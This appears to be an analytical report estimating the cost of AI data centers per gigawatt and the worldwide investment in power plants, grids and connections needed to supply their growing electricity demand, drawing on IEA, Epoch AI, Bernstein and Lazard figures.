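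The estimated cost per GW has barely changed since Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which put it at $44 billion. The current figure of $38 billion looks 14% lower because the units differ. The older figure was per GW of server power, which excludes some of the IT equipment. Dividing $44 billion by Epoch AI's conversion factor of 1.14 gives $38.6 billion.

### Inside the fence

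In one of the more detailed breakdowns, the investment firm Bernstein put the total cost at about $35 billion per GW, or $5.9 million for each rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips and its share of the building, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). These figures imply about 169 kilowatts (kW) per rack. The IEA gives 130 kW for the rack alone, so Bernstein is probably measuring the power of the whole facility.

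| Part of a 1 GW data center | Share of cost | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 39% | $13.7 billion |
| Networking | 13% | $4.6 billion |
| Other processors and storage | About 4% | $1.4 billion |
| Generators and turbines | 6% | $2.1 billion |
| Transformers | 5% | $1.8 billion |
| Uninterruptible power supplies | 4% | $1.4 billion |
| Cooling | 4% | $1.4 billion |
| Other mechanical and electrical equipment | About 14% | $4.9 billion |
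| Building and everything else | About 11% | $3.9 billion |

The last two rows are remainders. Bernstein attributes close to a third of the total to mechanical and electrical systems, but the items it names add up to only 19%. Switchgear, the equipment that routes power and cuts it off during a fault, presumably accounts for part of the rest.

Computing hardware costs about $20 billion per GW, and everything else costs about $15 billion. Nvidia's gross profit is $10 billion per GW, or about 29% of the total.

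Other estimates run from $30 billion to $60 billion. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives $32 billion for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Epoch expected to pass 1 GW of facility power in 2026. The IEA gives $40 billion to $50 billion per GW for cutting-edge AI data centers. Nvidia's 2025 figure was $50 billion to $60 billion, which Bernstein thought reflected future chips.

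The newer chips seem to cost more. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an estimate from Young Liu, chairman of the server maker Foxconn, of $47 billion for a one-gigawatt site using Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation. The site would hold up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, or $32 billion of computing hardware. The remaining $15 billion is almost the same as in Bernstein's estimate, so the racks account for nearly all of the difference between the two.

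That conflicts with Epoch AI's finding that the cost of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat. Memory prices may explain part of the increase, since the IEA found that they rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. Foxconn also sells these racks, and its figure is a maximum. Morgan Stanley's estimate of around $8 million per rack would lower the hardware cost to about $28 billion.

The total also depends on the supplier. Bernstein calculates that racks built around ASICs, chips designed for a narrower purpose than GPUs, would cut it by about 19%. Local wages, taxes and negotiated discounts also change the cost. A reasonable central figure is $35 billion for a site built with 2025 hardware.

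### The power supply outside the fence

The cheapest new plant that can run on demand is usually a combined-cycle gas plant, which uses the waste heat from its gas turbines to make more electricity. *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), by the investment bank Lazard, reports recent quotes of $2,400 to $2,600 per kW for plants that will open after 2028. A 1 GW plant would therefore cost about $2.5 billion.

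The plant also needs fuel. Craighill (2026) argues in *Why the true cost of new gas plants is much higher* that pipelines, fuel and gas storage can add about 30% to a project's total cost. The article is an opinion piece from GridLab, which advises on power grids. Part of the 30% is fuel, which is a running cost, so adding the full 30% gives a cautious total of $3.25 billion.

Estimates of the rise in gas turbine prices vary widely. *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026), which discusses the October earnings call of GE Vernova, a leading manufacturer, puts the rise at 50%. The research firm Melius estimates that prices rose about 300% over three years, to four times their earlier level, according to *AI热潮太费电 燃气轮机价格3年涨了300%* (2026), a report on the Chinese business news site 每经网. The two estimates probably start from different dates or cover different machines,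 so neither is a safe measure of the whole market.

Even the larger increase is small next to the data center's $35 billion cost. A 1 GW combined-cycle plant needs roughly two large turbines, and 每经网 gives a price of more than $250 million for each. If that price has quadrupled, the increase accounts for about $375 million, or 1% of the cost of the data center.

An off-grid power plant for a data center needs spare turbines to cover breakdowns and maintenance. The IEA calculates that a 1 GW data center needs roughly 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines on site. It assumes $1,450 per kW for large 300 MW turbines and $2,500 per kW for small 50 MW ones. Small turbines cost more per kW but need less spare capacity, because each failure removes less power. At those prices, 1.7 GW of large turbines would cost about $2.5 billion and 1.3 GW of small ones about $3.3 billion, excluding pipelines.

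Solar power needs a different calculation because a panel's average output is much lower than its rated capacity. Lazard's cost range for large solar farms has a midpoint of $69 per megawatt-hour (MWh). If panels average a quarter of their rated output and last 30 years, that midpoint equals about $1,750 per kW of rated capacity at Lazard's financing cost, including upkeep.

The site would need perhaps 3.5 GW of solar panels, at about $6 billion, to supply an average of 0.75 GW and allow for winter and battery losses. It would also need 12 gigawatt-hours of batteries to carry the average load through 16 hours without much sun, which would cost $3 billion at an assumed $250 per kilowatt-hour. The site would still need the grid or gas turbines during a run of cloudy days.

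The IEA says nuclear plants cost a fifth to a tenth as much per kW as AI data centers. Combined with its range for data centers, this implies that nuclear plants cost $4,000 to $10,000 per kW. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost more, at roughly $35 billion for 2.2 GW, or about $16,000 per kW. Lazard's figures assume that the second of them cost about 30% less than the first, so costs might fall as builders gain experience.

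The grid connection and any upgrades to the surrounding grid are the hardest costs to estimate. A site next to a strong substation may need little beyond its own equipment, while a remote one may need new high-voltage lines. An allowance of $1 billion per GW is an assumption, and the true cost could be several times higher where the grid is congested.

| Supply for the 1 GW site | Cost per kW | Total, including $1 billion for the grid where needed | Computing cost divided by supply cost |
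|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas plant | $2,400–2,600 | About $4.3 billion | 4.7 |
| On-site gas with spare turbines | $1,450–2,500 | $3.2–4.2 billion, no grid | 4.8–6.3 |
| Solar panels and batteries | About $1,750 for the panels | About $10 billion | 2 |
| New nuclear plant, IEA range | $4,000–10,000 | $5–11 billion | 1.8–4 |

### The ratio

With the combined-cycle plant, the energy supply costs $4.25 billion: $2.5 billion for the plant, $0.75 billion for the pipeline and other fuel costs, and $1 billion for the grid. Bernstein's figure for computing hardware is $20 billion, almost five times as much. With Foxconn's more expensive racks, the hardware would cost more than seven times as much as the energy supply. If the grid work cost $3 billion, hardware at Bernstein's figure would still cost about three times as much as the energy supply.

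The data center and its energy supply together cost about $39 billion, and the supply accounts for $4.25 billion of that, or 11%. Energy's share rises to 24% if it also includes the generators, transformers and uninterruptible power supplies, which Bernstein puts at $5.3 billion. The IEA's worldwide share for 2025 is 19%, which includes some of the equipment on data center sites.

McKinsey's estimate of energy's share is lower, at about 6%. *GPU Cost per kW_IT*, an online summary of cost estimates, reports that McKinsey assigned $0.3 trillion of the $5.2 trillion in its middle scenario to power. The $0.3 trillion works out to $2.4 billion per GW, close to the cost of the gas plant alone. McKinsey may have left out grid work or assumed that existing plants would supply some of the electricity.

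Electricity is also a small part of the yearly cost. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a data center with 1 GW of IT power costs $8.5 billion a year, including a yearly charge for the hardware and building. It assumes 71% utilization, an extra 14% of electricity for cooling and other overheads, and a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, which puts the electricity bill at about $590 million, or 7% of the total.

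Bernstein and Foxconn both put the cost of electricity at about $1.3 billion a year. Bernstein's figure assumes 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and matches a site that draws its full 1 GW all year, which real sites don't do. At 75% utilization and the same price, electricity would cost just under $1 billion a year.

The way a company gets its electricity therefore makes only a moderate difference to its costs. Gas Outlook (2026) reports that Lazard's average for combined-cycle gas rose from $78 per MWh in 2025 to $90 in 2026. This is a levelized cost, meaning the cost of building and running a plant spread over all the electricity it produces. At Lazard's prices, 6.6 TWh would cost:

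- about $470 million a year from a restarted nuclear plant, at $71 per MWh
- about $590 million from an average new combined-cycle plant
- about $700 million from a gas plant at the latest construction quotes, at $107 per MWh
- about $1.4 billion from small modular reactors, at $214 per MWh, a figure Lazard calls highly illustrative

Lazard's midpoint for solar with storage, about $109 per MWh, is close to the cost of power from the gas plant at current quotes. But that figure is for a typical project on the grid, which does not have to supply a data center through the night on its own.

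### What a year's delay costs

A company that has bought $20 billion of chips but can't switch them on loses money quickly, because newer chips will soon make them less valuable. Epoch AI estimates yearly costs by multiplying the purchase price of servers and networking by 0.24 and that of the facility by 0.13. These factors cover the loss of value and the cost of the money tied up.

Bernstein's figures imply an annual cost of $4.8 billion for the computing hardware and just under $2 billion for the rest. A fully equipped site that waits a year for power costs its owner about $6.8 billion, or roughly $560 million a month. The yearly cost is more than two and a half times the price of the gas plant.

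On these numbers, a developer with servers on order would have good reason to pay much more for an earlier place in the line for turbines. If turbine prices doubled again, a 1 GW plant would cost about $500 million more, which is less than the cost of one month's delay. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reported in July that the company was already taking reservations for 2031.

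The same reasoning applies to expensive on-site electricity. The IEA estimates that it costs $180 to $220 per MWh when turbines are available 85% of the time. Large industrial customers in the cheapest American states pay as little as $60 per MWh for grid power. For this site, the difference is $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion a year, which is less than a two-month delay would cost.

However, $6.8 billion is the cost for an owner who has already bought everything. A company that sees the delay coming can postpone its server orders and leave only the building idle, which costs about $2 billion a year plus any lost profit. It might also get better chips by waiting. If it instead used on-site power for five years to open one year earlier, it would pay an extra $4 billion to $5 billion, and would need at least $2 billion of additional profit from that year to justify the choice.

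The value of speed also depends on how long the hardware stays useful. Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly cost rises from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion if IT equipment lasts three years, and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. A shorter hardware life makes each month of delay more expensive. It also raises the revenue a data center must earn, and a site that can't earn that much would lose less money by opening late.

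Paying for on-site generation to get power early is worthwhile only if it is faster than waiting for the grid. The IEA warns that turbine shortages, permits and limited pipeline capacity could eliminate that advantage.

### How many gigawatts would $4 trillion buy?

At $35 billion per GW, the IEA's $4 trillion would buy about 114 GW of data centers. The IEA projects that their yearly electricity use will grow by 465 to 515 TWh by 2030, which equals an average draw of 53 to 59 GW. At 75% utilization, that requires 71 to 78 GW of rated capacity.

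| Cost per GW | Capacity for $4 trillion | Average draw at 75% | Yearly electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 133 GW | 100 GW | 880 TWh |
| $35 billion | 114 GW | 86 GW | 750 TWh |
| $40 billion | 100 GW | 75 GW | 660 TWh |
| $47 billion | 85 GW | 64 GW | 560 TWh |
| $50 billion | 80 GW | 60 GW | 530 TWh |

In every row, electricity use is higher than the IEA projects, though only slightly at $50 billion per GW. The money is therefore enough to build the data centers behind the projection. At $35 billion per GW, electricity use would be about 50% higher than projected, so the lower cost estimates need some explanation.

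One reason for the gap is that some of the spending goes to replacement servers, which add little or no capacity. Companies will also spend in 2029 and 2030 on sites that open later, and sites that have just opened will still be filling up. If the 114 GW of new capacity drew half its rated power on average in 2030, it would use about 500 TWh that year, in line with the projection.

The IEA's capacity figures support the same conclusion. In April, the IEA expected the capacity of uninterruptible power supplies in data centers to rise by more than 100 GW by 2030, roughly matching the growth in data center capacity. At $40 billion per GW, 100 GW would cost $4 trillion. If that capacity accounted for all the projected growth in electricity use, its utilization would be 53% to 59%, which is low for a hyperscaler but close to the 57% average at smaller shared sites.

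O'Sullivan's 120 GW is harder to fit within the budget. At the IEA's price for cutting-edge sites, the AI share alone, at least 90 GW, would cost $3.6 trillion to $4.5 trillion, leaving little or nothing for conventional data centers and replacement servers. At Epoch AI's $30 billion per GW, all 120 GW would cost $3.6 trillion, which fits more easily. The IEA may expect many of the new sites to cost less than the cutting-edge ones.

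The total of 114 GW over five years is also compatible with estimates of chip production. The IEA cites analysts who estimate that memory production can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. The total averages about 23 GW a year, including cooling and conventional data centers. The memory limit still leaves little room for a much faster buildout in the next year or two.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the IEA's investment and electricity figures have a common source. Its electricity model starts from expected server shipments, and in April the agency wrote that its estimates of data center growth implied $3.9 trillion of investment between 2026 and 2030. The November figure is very likely an update of that total, so it probably also starts in 2026. Only the cost per GW, which comes from Epoch AI and Bernstein, is independent. It supports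 the link between the investment and the capacity, but it can't show whether companies will build that much.

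## How much investment in power plants and grids does the added demand require?

The growth in data centers' electricity use to 2030 requires roughly $190 billion to $580 billion of new power plants and grid equipment worldwide. This range is a rough calculation from published costs, not an IEA estimate. It equals 2% to 7% of global power sector spending over five years if spending stays at the 2026 level. The share is far larger in the few places where data centers cluster.

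### From average load to power plants

The projected rise of about 515 TWh a year equals a constant draw of 59 GW. Power companies need more than 59 GW of plants to supply it because they have to meet peak demand, which is higher than the average.

The size of that peak is uncertain. If sites draw 75% of their grid-connected capacity on average, an average draw of 59 GW requires 78 GW of connections. The sites are unlikely to reach their limits at the same moment, so their combined peak might be only 10% above the average, or 65 GW. But a heat wave raises the cooling load at every site in a region at once, and a utility that has promised a customer 1 GW normally plans to deliver 1 GW.

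Lines and transformers also lose some electricity as heat. A 5% loss is a reasonable assumption for large sites, which connect at high voltage. Grid planners keep spare generating capacity for breakdowns and extreme weather, often around 15% of peak demand.

| Step | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average load | 59 GW | 59 GW |
| Peak load | 65 GW | 78 GW |
| Peak load plus 5% losses | 68 GW | 83 GW |
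| Plants needed with a 15% reserve | 78 GW | 95 GW |

The result is 1.3 to 1.6 times the average load. Power companies could build less where existing plants sit idle for much of the year, or where a data center agrees to use less power when electricity supply is tightest.

Planners need these gigawatts to be available at any hour. Wind and solar farms can't guarantee that on their own, yet much of the new supply will be renewable. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026) forecasts that renewables and nuclear will supply half of the world's electricity by the end of the decade.

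If solar farms around the world average 20% of their rated output, supplying all 59 GW from solar would take about 310 GW of panels, allowing for losses. The grid would still need batteries or other plants at night.

A gigawatt of solar cost about $0.7 billion on average in 2025, down from around $3 billion in 2015, according to the IEA's investment report. At the 2025 price, 310 GW of solar would cost about $217 billion. Building 78 to 95 GW of combined-cycle gas plants at prices recently quoted in the US would cost about $195 billion to $237 billion, excluding fuel.

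### Estimating the cost

The closest IEA figure is the $105 billion that the energy sector invested for data centers in 2025, which the agency says was more than all energy investment in Africa that year. A matching figure for 2026 to 2030 is unconfirmed. If energy's share of data center investment stayed at its 2025 level of 19%, about $740 billion of the projected $4 trillion would go to energy.

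That sum is too high for power plants and grids alone, because the $105 billion also covers equipment on data center sites. Bernstein prices generators, transformers and uninterruptible power supplies at $5.3 billion per GW. Data centers' electricity use rose by about 70 TWh in 2025, which requires about 10.7 GW of capacity at 75% utilization. The on-site equipment for that capacity would have cost about $57 billion, leaving $48 billion for plants and grids, or roughly $0.7 billion per added TWh. At the same rate, 515 TWh would require about $350 billion.

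Costs per kilowatt offer another way to make the estimate:

| Estimate | Power plants | Grid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 78 GW of gas at $1,450 per kW: $113 billion | $1 billion per GW of connections: $78 billion | About $190 billion |
| Middle | 95 GW of gas at $2,500 per kW: $237 billion | $1 billion per GW of connections: $78 billion | About $315 billion |
| High | The same gas plants plus 155 GW of solar: $345 billion | $3 billion per GW of connections: $235 billion | About $580 billion |

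In the high estimate, solar farms supply half of the electricity, and gas plants can cover the full peak when the sun isn't shining. This mix costs more to build but saves fuel. None of the three totals includes gas pipelines.

The low estimate would be optimistic for the United States, where developers now pay much more than $1,450 per kW for a combined-cycle plant. It is more plausible worldwide, because many of the new data centers will be in China, where power plants cost far less. The grid costs are assumptions and the weakest part of the calculation.

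The middle estimate is close to the $350 billion derived from the IEA's figures for 2025 spending. The agreement is encouraging, but a rate based on a single year is unreliable. Companies may have spent money in 2025 on plants that will open in 2028, and some of the data centers that opened in 2025 ran on existing plants.

Assigning data centers a proportional share of all power-sector investment gives a much higher total, about $800 billion over five years. That is a tenth of the sector's investment, matching data centers' share of about a tenth of the growth in the world's electricity use to 2030. The total includes the replacement of old lines and plants that serve other customers, so it is better read as a ceiling than as an estimate of what data center growth requires.

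### Next to the world's energy investment

The IEA expects $3.4 trillion of energy investment in 2026, of which $1.6 trillion goes to the power sector. Its breakdown shows where the power-sector money goes:

| Part of power-sector investment | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Renewable power | $665 billion |
| Gas-fired power | Nearly $120 billion |
| Nuclear power | Over $80 billion |
| Coal and other generation | About $85 billion |
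| Grids | About $550 billion |
| Batteries | Over $100 billion |

The figure for coal and other generation is calculated by subtraction. Subtracting grids and batteries from $1.6 trillion leaves about $950 billion for generation, and the IEA's statement that renewables make up 70% of generation spending implies the same total. Spending is $365 billion on solar, or $1 billion a day, $200 billion on wind and $75 billion on hydropower.

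At the 2026 rate, the power sector would spend $8 trillion over five years. The middle estimate for data centers, $315 billion, is about 4% of that. For grids alone, the estimates range from $16 billion to $47 billion a year, or 3% to 9% of current global grid spending.

Data centers have a much larger effect on gas power. Companies ordered 130 GW of new gas-fired plants in 2025, the most in 25 years, and the IEA names American data centers as a major reason. Those orders exceed the 78 to 95 GW of plants that data centers' growth to 2030 would require worldwide. Even if gas plants supplied all of that growth, at least a quarter of the ordered capacity would serve other customers, replace old plants, or supply data centers that open after 2030.

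The IEA values gas turbine orders for on-site generation at $28 billion and attributes nearly all of them to the technology sector. Since the start of 2025, orders to supply American data centers directly have been worth more than all the gas plant orders in any other country. The IEA warns that strong demand in the United States and the Middle East leaves fewer turbines for everyone else, including countries that the gas industry hopes will import its fuel.

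### Why most of the grid spending would be needed anyway

The IEA forecasts that global electricity use will rise from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centers account for 515 TWh of that increase, or just under 10%. In 2025, global demand grew by 3%, or about 820 TWh, and data centers accounted for about 9% of that growth, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

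China alone would add about as much electricity demand in 2026 as the world's data centers will add in five years. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts that Chinese demand will rise by 5.5% in 2026, supported by manufacturing and electric vehicle charging. China uses very roughly 10,000 TWh a year, so the increase would be about 550 TWh. The same report forecasts 7% growth in India's demand.

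Cooling is another large source of growth. Zhitong Finance's account of the outlook attributes more than 40% of the growth in the world's energy demand by 2035 to cooling in all three IEA scenarios. It also reports that in emerging economies outside China, about 85% of households face high heat but fewer than 20% own an air conditioner.

That percentage probably refers to useful energy, the term Evans uses for a nearly identical figure. Useful energy is the service people receive, here the heat removed from a room. An air conditioner typically removes about three units of heat for each unit of electricity it uses, so cooling's share of electricity growth will be smaller than 40%.

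Air conditioning requires a lot of investment relative to the electricity it uses, because people switch it on at the same time. If a group of air conditioners can draw up to 1 GW and runs for the equivalent of 1,500 hours a year at full power, it uses 1.5 TWh. A data center with a 1 GW connection uses about 6.6 TWh a year at 75% utilization. Both need about 1 GW of plants and lines at the peak, so air conditioning needs more than four times as much capacity per TWh. Data centers' share of the growth in electricity use may therefore overstate their share of the capacity that power companies have to build.

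Grid companies also have to replace equipment that wears out. If lines and transformers last 40 years, a fortieth of the grid needs replacing every year even when demand is flat. Wind and solar farms need new lines too, since the best sites are often far from cities and old power plants.

The IEA was calling for more grid spending before the Hormuz crisis gave governments another reason to electrify. *Rising electricity demand exposes global grid investment shortfall*, an article in the South African trade magazine *Energize*, puts grid investment at around $400 billion a year and the necessary increase at about 50%, which implies about $600 billion a year.

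The IEA expects investment of $550 billion in 2026, which would be three-quarters of the way from $400 billion to that target, though part of the rise reflects higher equipment prices.

The International Renewable Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that promotes renewable energy, gives a larger figure for grid investment of $10 trillion to 2035. If that covers 2026 to 2035, it averages $1 trillion a year, nearly twice the 2026 level. Data centers' $16 billion to $47 billion a year would be 2% to 5% of that average. The figure's start year and scenario are unconfirmed, so the gap between the two agencies' figures may come from different assumptions about climate policy.

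### What faster electrification would require

Worldwide totals for power-sector and grid investment under the outlook's different scenarios are also unconfirmed. The clearest published example is for the European Union. Kizhakedath (2026) reports in *European Union Grid Investment Could Reach $120 Billion Annually*, an article for the trade site GreentechLead, that EU grid investment would average $120 billion a year through 2040 under the Accelerated Response Case (ARC), in which countries electrify faster and do more for energy security. That is more than twice the average of the previous 15 years.

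That comes to about $1.8 trillion from 2026 to 2040, which is total grid spending rather than the increase over the Stated Policies Scenario. If grid investment has already risen, the increase also looks larger compared with the previous 15 years than it would compared with today's spending.

Under the ARC, the EU would meet a European Commission proposal to raise electricity's share of final energy use from about 24% to 46% by 2040. This would add more than 1,000 TWh of electricity use a year, which is more than France and Germany together use today. Transport accounts for about half of the increase, so European vehicles alone would add roughly as much electricity demand by 2040 as the world's data centers add by 2030. Much of the rest comes from electric boilers and furnaces in industry and heat pumps in buildings, and little comes from AI.

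The EU would also spend an average of $185 billion a year on the vehicles, heat pumps and industrial equipment, up from $75 billion in 2020–2025. These purchases are separate from the $120 billion for grids, though the two depend on each other. Kizhakedath reports that electricity costs at least three times as much as gas in 13 EU countries. If households there keep their gas boilers, the EU will need less new grid capacity than the ARC assumes.

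The IEA's *Energy and AI* report of April 2025 projected that Europe's data centers would add about 45 TWh between 2024 and 2030. That is less than 5% of the increase in the ARC, although the ARC covers a longer period. Even if data center growth in Europe were several times higher, electrification would account for most of the new demand.

### Where data centers dominate

Data centers used about 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025. In Ireland, they used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. The Electric Power Research Institute estimated that they used about a quarter of Virginia's electricity in 2023.

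Data centers cluster because earlier ones bring fiber-optic cables, trained staff, and nearby customers who need fast connections, and new ones benefit from all three. Grid capacity, however, is hard to share over long distances. Surplus power in Spain can't supply a substation in Dublin without lines to carry it.

A single large data center can greatly increase demand on a small grid. A 1 GW site at 75% utilization would use 0.02% of the world's electricity, but it would raise consumption in Ireland, which uses a little over 30 TWh a year, by about a fifth. Ireland would need new plants or import cables to supply that one customer, along with high-voltage lines to reach it.

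Zhitong Finance reports that, according to the outlook, data centers already planned in some of the main growth markets would need more electricity than those markets' current peak demand. This is an upper limit, since it assumes that developers build everything they have announced. Even a utility that expected only half of the projects to go ahead would have to expand its system by more than half.

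The growth is also concentrated at the national level. *Energy and AI* projected that the United States and China would account for nearly 80% of the growth in data centers' electricity use to 2030, and that data centers would make up almost half of all growth in American electricity demand. The worldwide share of about 10% averages very different countries, so it is a poor guide to how much American utilities need to invest.

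The lack of power-sector investment is most serious in emerging economies other than China. They have two-thirds of the world's population but receive only 20% of power-sector investment, according to the IEA. In the agency's exploratory scenarios, they account for more than half of the growth in energy investment over the next ten years, up from 10% over the past decade. Few of the largest data centers are in these countries, so a fall in AI spending would do little to reduce their investment needs, but it might make turbines and transformers easier for them to buy.

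### If demand is higher or lower

The IEA's 2025 report included four cases for data centers' electricity consumption, which differ most clearly in 2035. Consumption that year reaches about 1,200 TWh in the Base Case. It exceeds 1,700 TWh in the Lift-Off Case, where people adopt AI faster and companies overcome shortages of power and equipment. The High Efficiency Case has the same demand for computing as the Base Case but better hardware and software, and reaches about 970 TWh. In the Headwinds Case, slower adoption and persistent bottlenecks hold consumption to about 700 TWh.

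The 2026 outlook may have updated these cases, but they still give a useful range. The table applies the costs per TWh estimated above to the growth from 485 TWh in 2025. The investment figures are again rough calculations, not IEA projections.

| Case | Growth, 2025–2035 | Average added load | Middle estimate of investment | Low to high estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headwinds | 215 TWh | 25 GW | $130 billion | $80–240 billion |
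| High Efficiency | 485 TWh | 55 GW | $300 billion | $180–550 billion |
| Base | 715 TWh | 82 GW | $440 billion | $270–810 billion |
| Lift-Off | 1,215 TWh | 139 GW | $745 billion | $450 billion–1.4 trillion |

Consumption in 2035 is about 2.4 times as high in the Lift-Off Case as in the Headwinds Case, but investment is almost six times as high. This is because power companies have to build for the growth in demand, which varies far more between the cases than total demand does. An error of 20% or 30% in a demand forecast can therefore cause a much larger error in the investment forecast.

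Even in the Lift-Off Case, the middle estimate of the investment required is about 5% of the $16 trillion that the power sector would spend worldwide over ten years at the 2026 rate. The high estimate is about 9%.

Each additional 100 TWh of demand in 2030 would require about $60 billion at the middle cost, with a range of $37 billion to $113 billion. The IEA sees more room for faster growth after 2030 than before, so the risk of underestimating investment is greater for the following decade.

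If AI demand disappoints, spending will fall more slowly than the forecasts. According to the IEA, decisions made well before the Middle East conflict effectively locked in around three-quarters of the energy investment expected in 2026. Utilities likewise have to order plants and power lines years before they know how much electricity a data center will use.

On most large grids, other customers could eventually use the extra capacity. The Headwinds and Base cases differ by 500 TWh in 2035, while global demand is growing by about 1,100 TWh every year. In a fast-growing economy, a plant built for a canceled data center might be needed within a few years. But a high-voltage line to a half-empty data center cluster in Virginia has few other uses, even if demand grows quickly elsewhere.

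## Who pays for the new power plants and grids, and can they be built in time?

Developers pay for the equipment on a data center's site, and usually for the line that connects it to the grid. Utilities, grid companies and power plant owners finance most of the rest and recover the cost from their customers over decades, so households can pay part of it. Building new plants and lines is unlikely to be enough on its own to keep up with demand in the fastest-growing data center clusters, because a data center takes one to three years to build and a new high-voltage line takes at least seven.

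### How the money reaches the power system

In April, the IEA expected energy to account for 20% of the $3.9 trillion invested in data centers from 2026 to 2030, or about $780 billion. This includes backup generators and uninterruptible power supplies, which developers buy themselves. Other companies usually own the substations and power plants elsewhere on the grid, and a technology company's capex does not cover them unless a contract or regulator requires the company to contribute.

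Developers contribute most directly through connection charges. A "shallow" charge covers only the link between the site and the grid, while a "deep" one also covers the upgrades the site requires further away. Suppose a 1 GW site needs $200 million of equipment to reach the nearest substation and $800 million of work on the lines behind it. With a shallow charge, the developer pays $200 million, and the grid company recovers the other $800 million from all its customers. With a deep charge, the developer pays the full $1 billion.

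Ireland and Singapore charge large new customers only for the direct connection, according to the IEA. PJM, the grid operator for all or parts of 13 US states from New Jersey to Illinois, also charges them for applicable grid upgrades. The law firm White & Case reports that the US Department of Energy proposed making facilities of 20 MW or more pay the full cost of the network upgrades they require.

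Costs that the connection charge doesn't cover normally go into regulated rates. A regulator approves the utility's investment and lets the utility collect the cost, plus a return, over the life of the asset. Customers pay partly for each kilowatt-hour they use and partly for the capacity they need. The regulator also decides how to divide the total among households, shops and factories, and a fair division may become unfair when a 1 GW customer arrives.

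Technology companies also pay for power plants through power purchase agreements (PPAs), long-term contracts to buy electricity, usually at a fixed price. The predictable income helps the plant's owner borrow the money for construction. In 2025, data center operators signed renewable PPAs covering more than 40 TWh.

A power purchase agreement (PPA) may not pay for the electricity a data center actually uses. A contracted solar farm may be far away, and at night the grid supplies the site from other plants. Some companies are therefore trying to match their use with low-emissions electricity hour by hour. The IEA finds that wind, solar and batteries can match up to 80% of hours at about the same cost as matching yearly totals, but that getting close to 100% costs more.

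Special tariffs for large users are the newest way to pay for power plants and grids. Virginia regulators have approved a separate rate class, effective January 2027, for customers above 25 MW that use power steadily. It includes minimum charges, exit fees and long-term commitments. In Canada, the utility Hydro-Québec has proposed charging data centers above 5 MW about twice what large customers pay now.

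A developer that builds its own power plant pays for it directly, but other customers can still end up paying more. If the site draws less from the grid, the grid's fixed costs are spread over fewer sales. If it takes the output of an existing plant next door, the grid needs a replacement. In December 2025, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power in the United States, limited such arrangements with existing plants in PJM. A plant can't withdraw capacity from the grid to serve a neighboring data center until the necessary upgrades are in service, and its owner has to pay for them, as JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* explains.

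### Building times

| Project | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Data center | 1–3 years |
| Solar or wind farm | 1–5 years |
| Gas plant | About 5 years' wait for a turbine, plus any remaining installation work |
| New high-voltage line | 7 years or more |
| New grid infrastructure in general, including planning and permits | 5–15 years |
| Large nuclear reactor | About 10 years of construction at Vogtle |

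The figures for data centers, renewables and grids come from the IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026). The nuclear figure covers only the two newest American reactors, which began construction in 2013 and commercial operation in 2023 and 2024. Chinese builders have generally been faster, so the ten-year figure is a poor guide to construction times in the rest of the world.

A data center that takes three years to build could be finished at least four years before a new high-voltage line requested on the day the project began. Many sites don't have to wait that long because existing lines and substations often have spare capacity. In many places, though, the wait for a grid connection is now five to ten years.

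Equipment shortages make the problem worse. Transformers take two to three years to arrive on average. Industry leaders surveyed by the IEA reported waits of up to four years for large power transformers and two to three years for cables, about twice as long as in 2021. But the IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures* identifies permitting as the main cause of delays in transmission projects, so more transformer factories would solve only part of the problem.

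Manufacturing is the bottleneck for gas turbines. The leading producers can make 50 to 60 GW a year, so the 130 GW ordered in 2025 would take them more than two years to build. After a long period of weak orders, they are expanding, but mostly within their existing factories. GE Vernova plans to reach 24 GW a year by 2028, and Siemens Energy plans to reach 30 GW between 2028 and 2030, up from 17 GW in 2024. Developers also have to compete with utilities for these turbines. Only about 10% of the 54 GW that American buyers ordered in 2025 could be identified as directly powering data centers.

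### The connection queues

More than 2,500 GW of projects are stuck in connection queues worldwide. The total includes renewable power plants and batteries as well as large loads such as data centers, so it doesn't measure unmet demand from AI.

The IEA estimates that better use of existing grids could make room for 1,200 to 1,600 GW of advanced-stage projects. Between 750 and 900 GW of this would come from non-firm connections, which let a customer or power plant connect sooner if it accepts limits on its use of the grid at certain times. Technical upgrades would provide the other 450 to 700 GW.

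Two of these upgrades are much faster than building a new line, though each suits only some parts of the grid. Grid operators normally set a fixed limit on how much power a line can carry, and dynamic line rating adjusts that limit to the weather. It takes one or two years to introduce and can add 20% to 30% to a line's capacity. Replacing the wires on existing towers takes three to four years and adds 50% to 100%.

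The 1,600 GW figure is the top of the range. Much of that capacity is probably solar, wind and batteries, which would help supply data centers but not at every hour.

Non-firm connections could work well for data centers, because the grid is short of capacity for only a small part of the year. The IEA calculates that if data centers could draw less power from the grid for 0.1% to 1% of hours, or about 9 to 88 hours a year, existing electricity systems would have room for all the new data centers it projects through 2035. During those hours, a site could run on batteries or backup generators, or postpone some of its computing.

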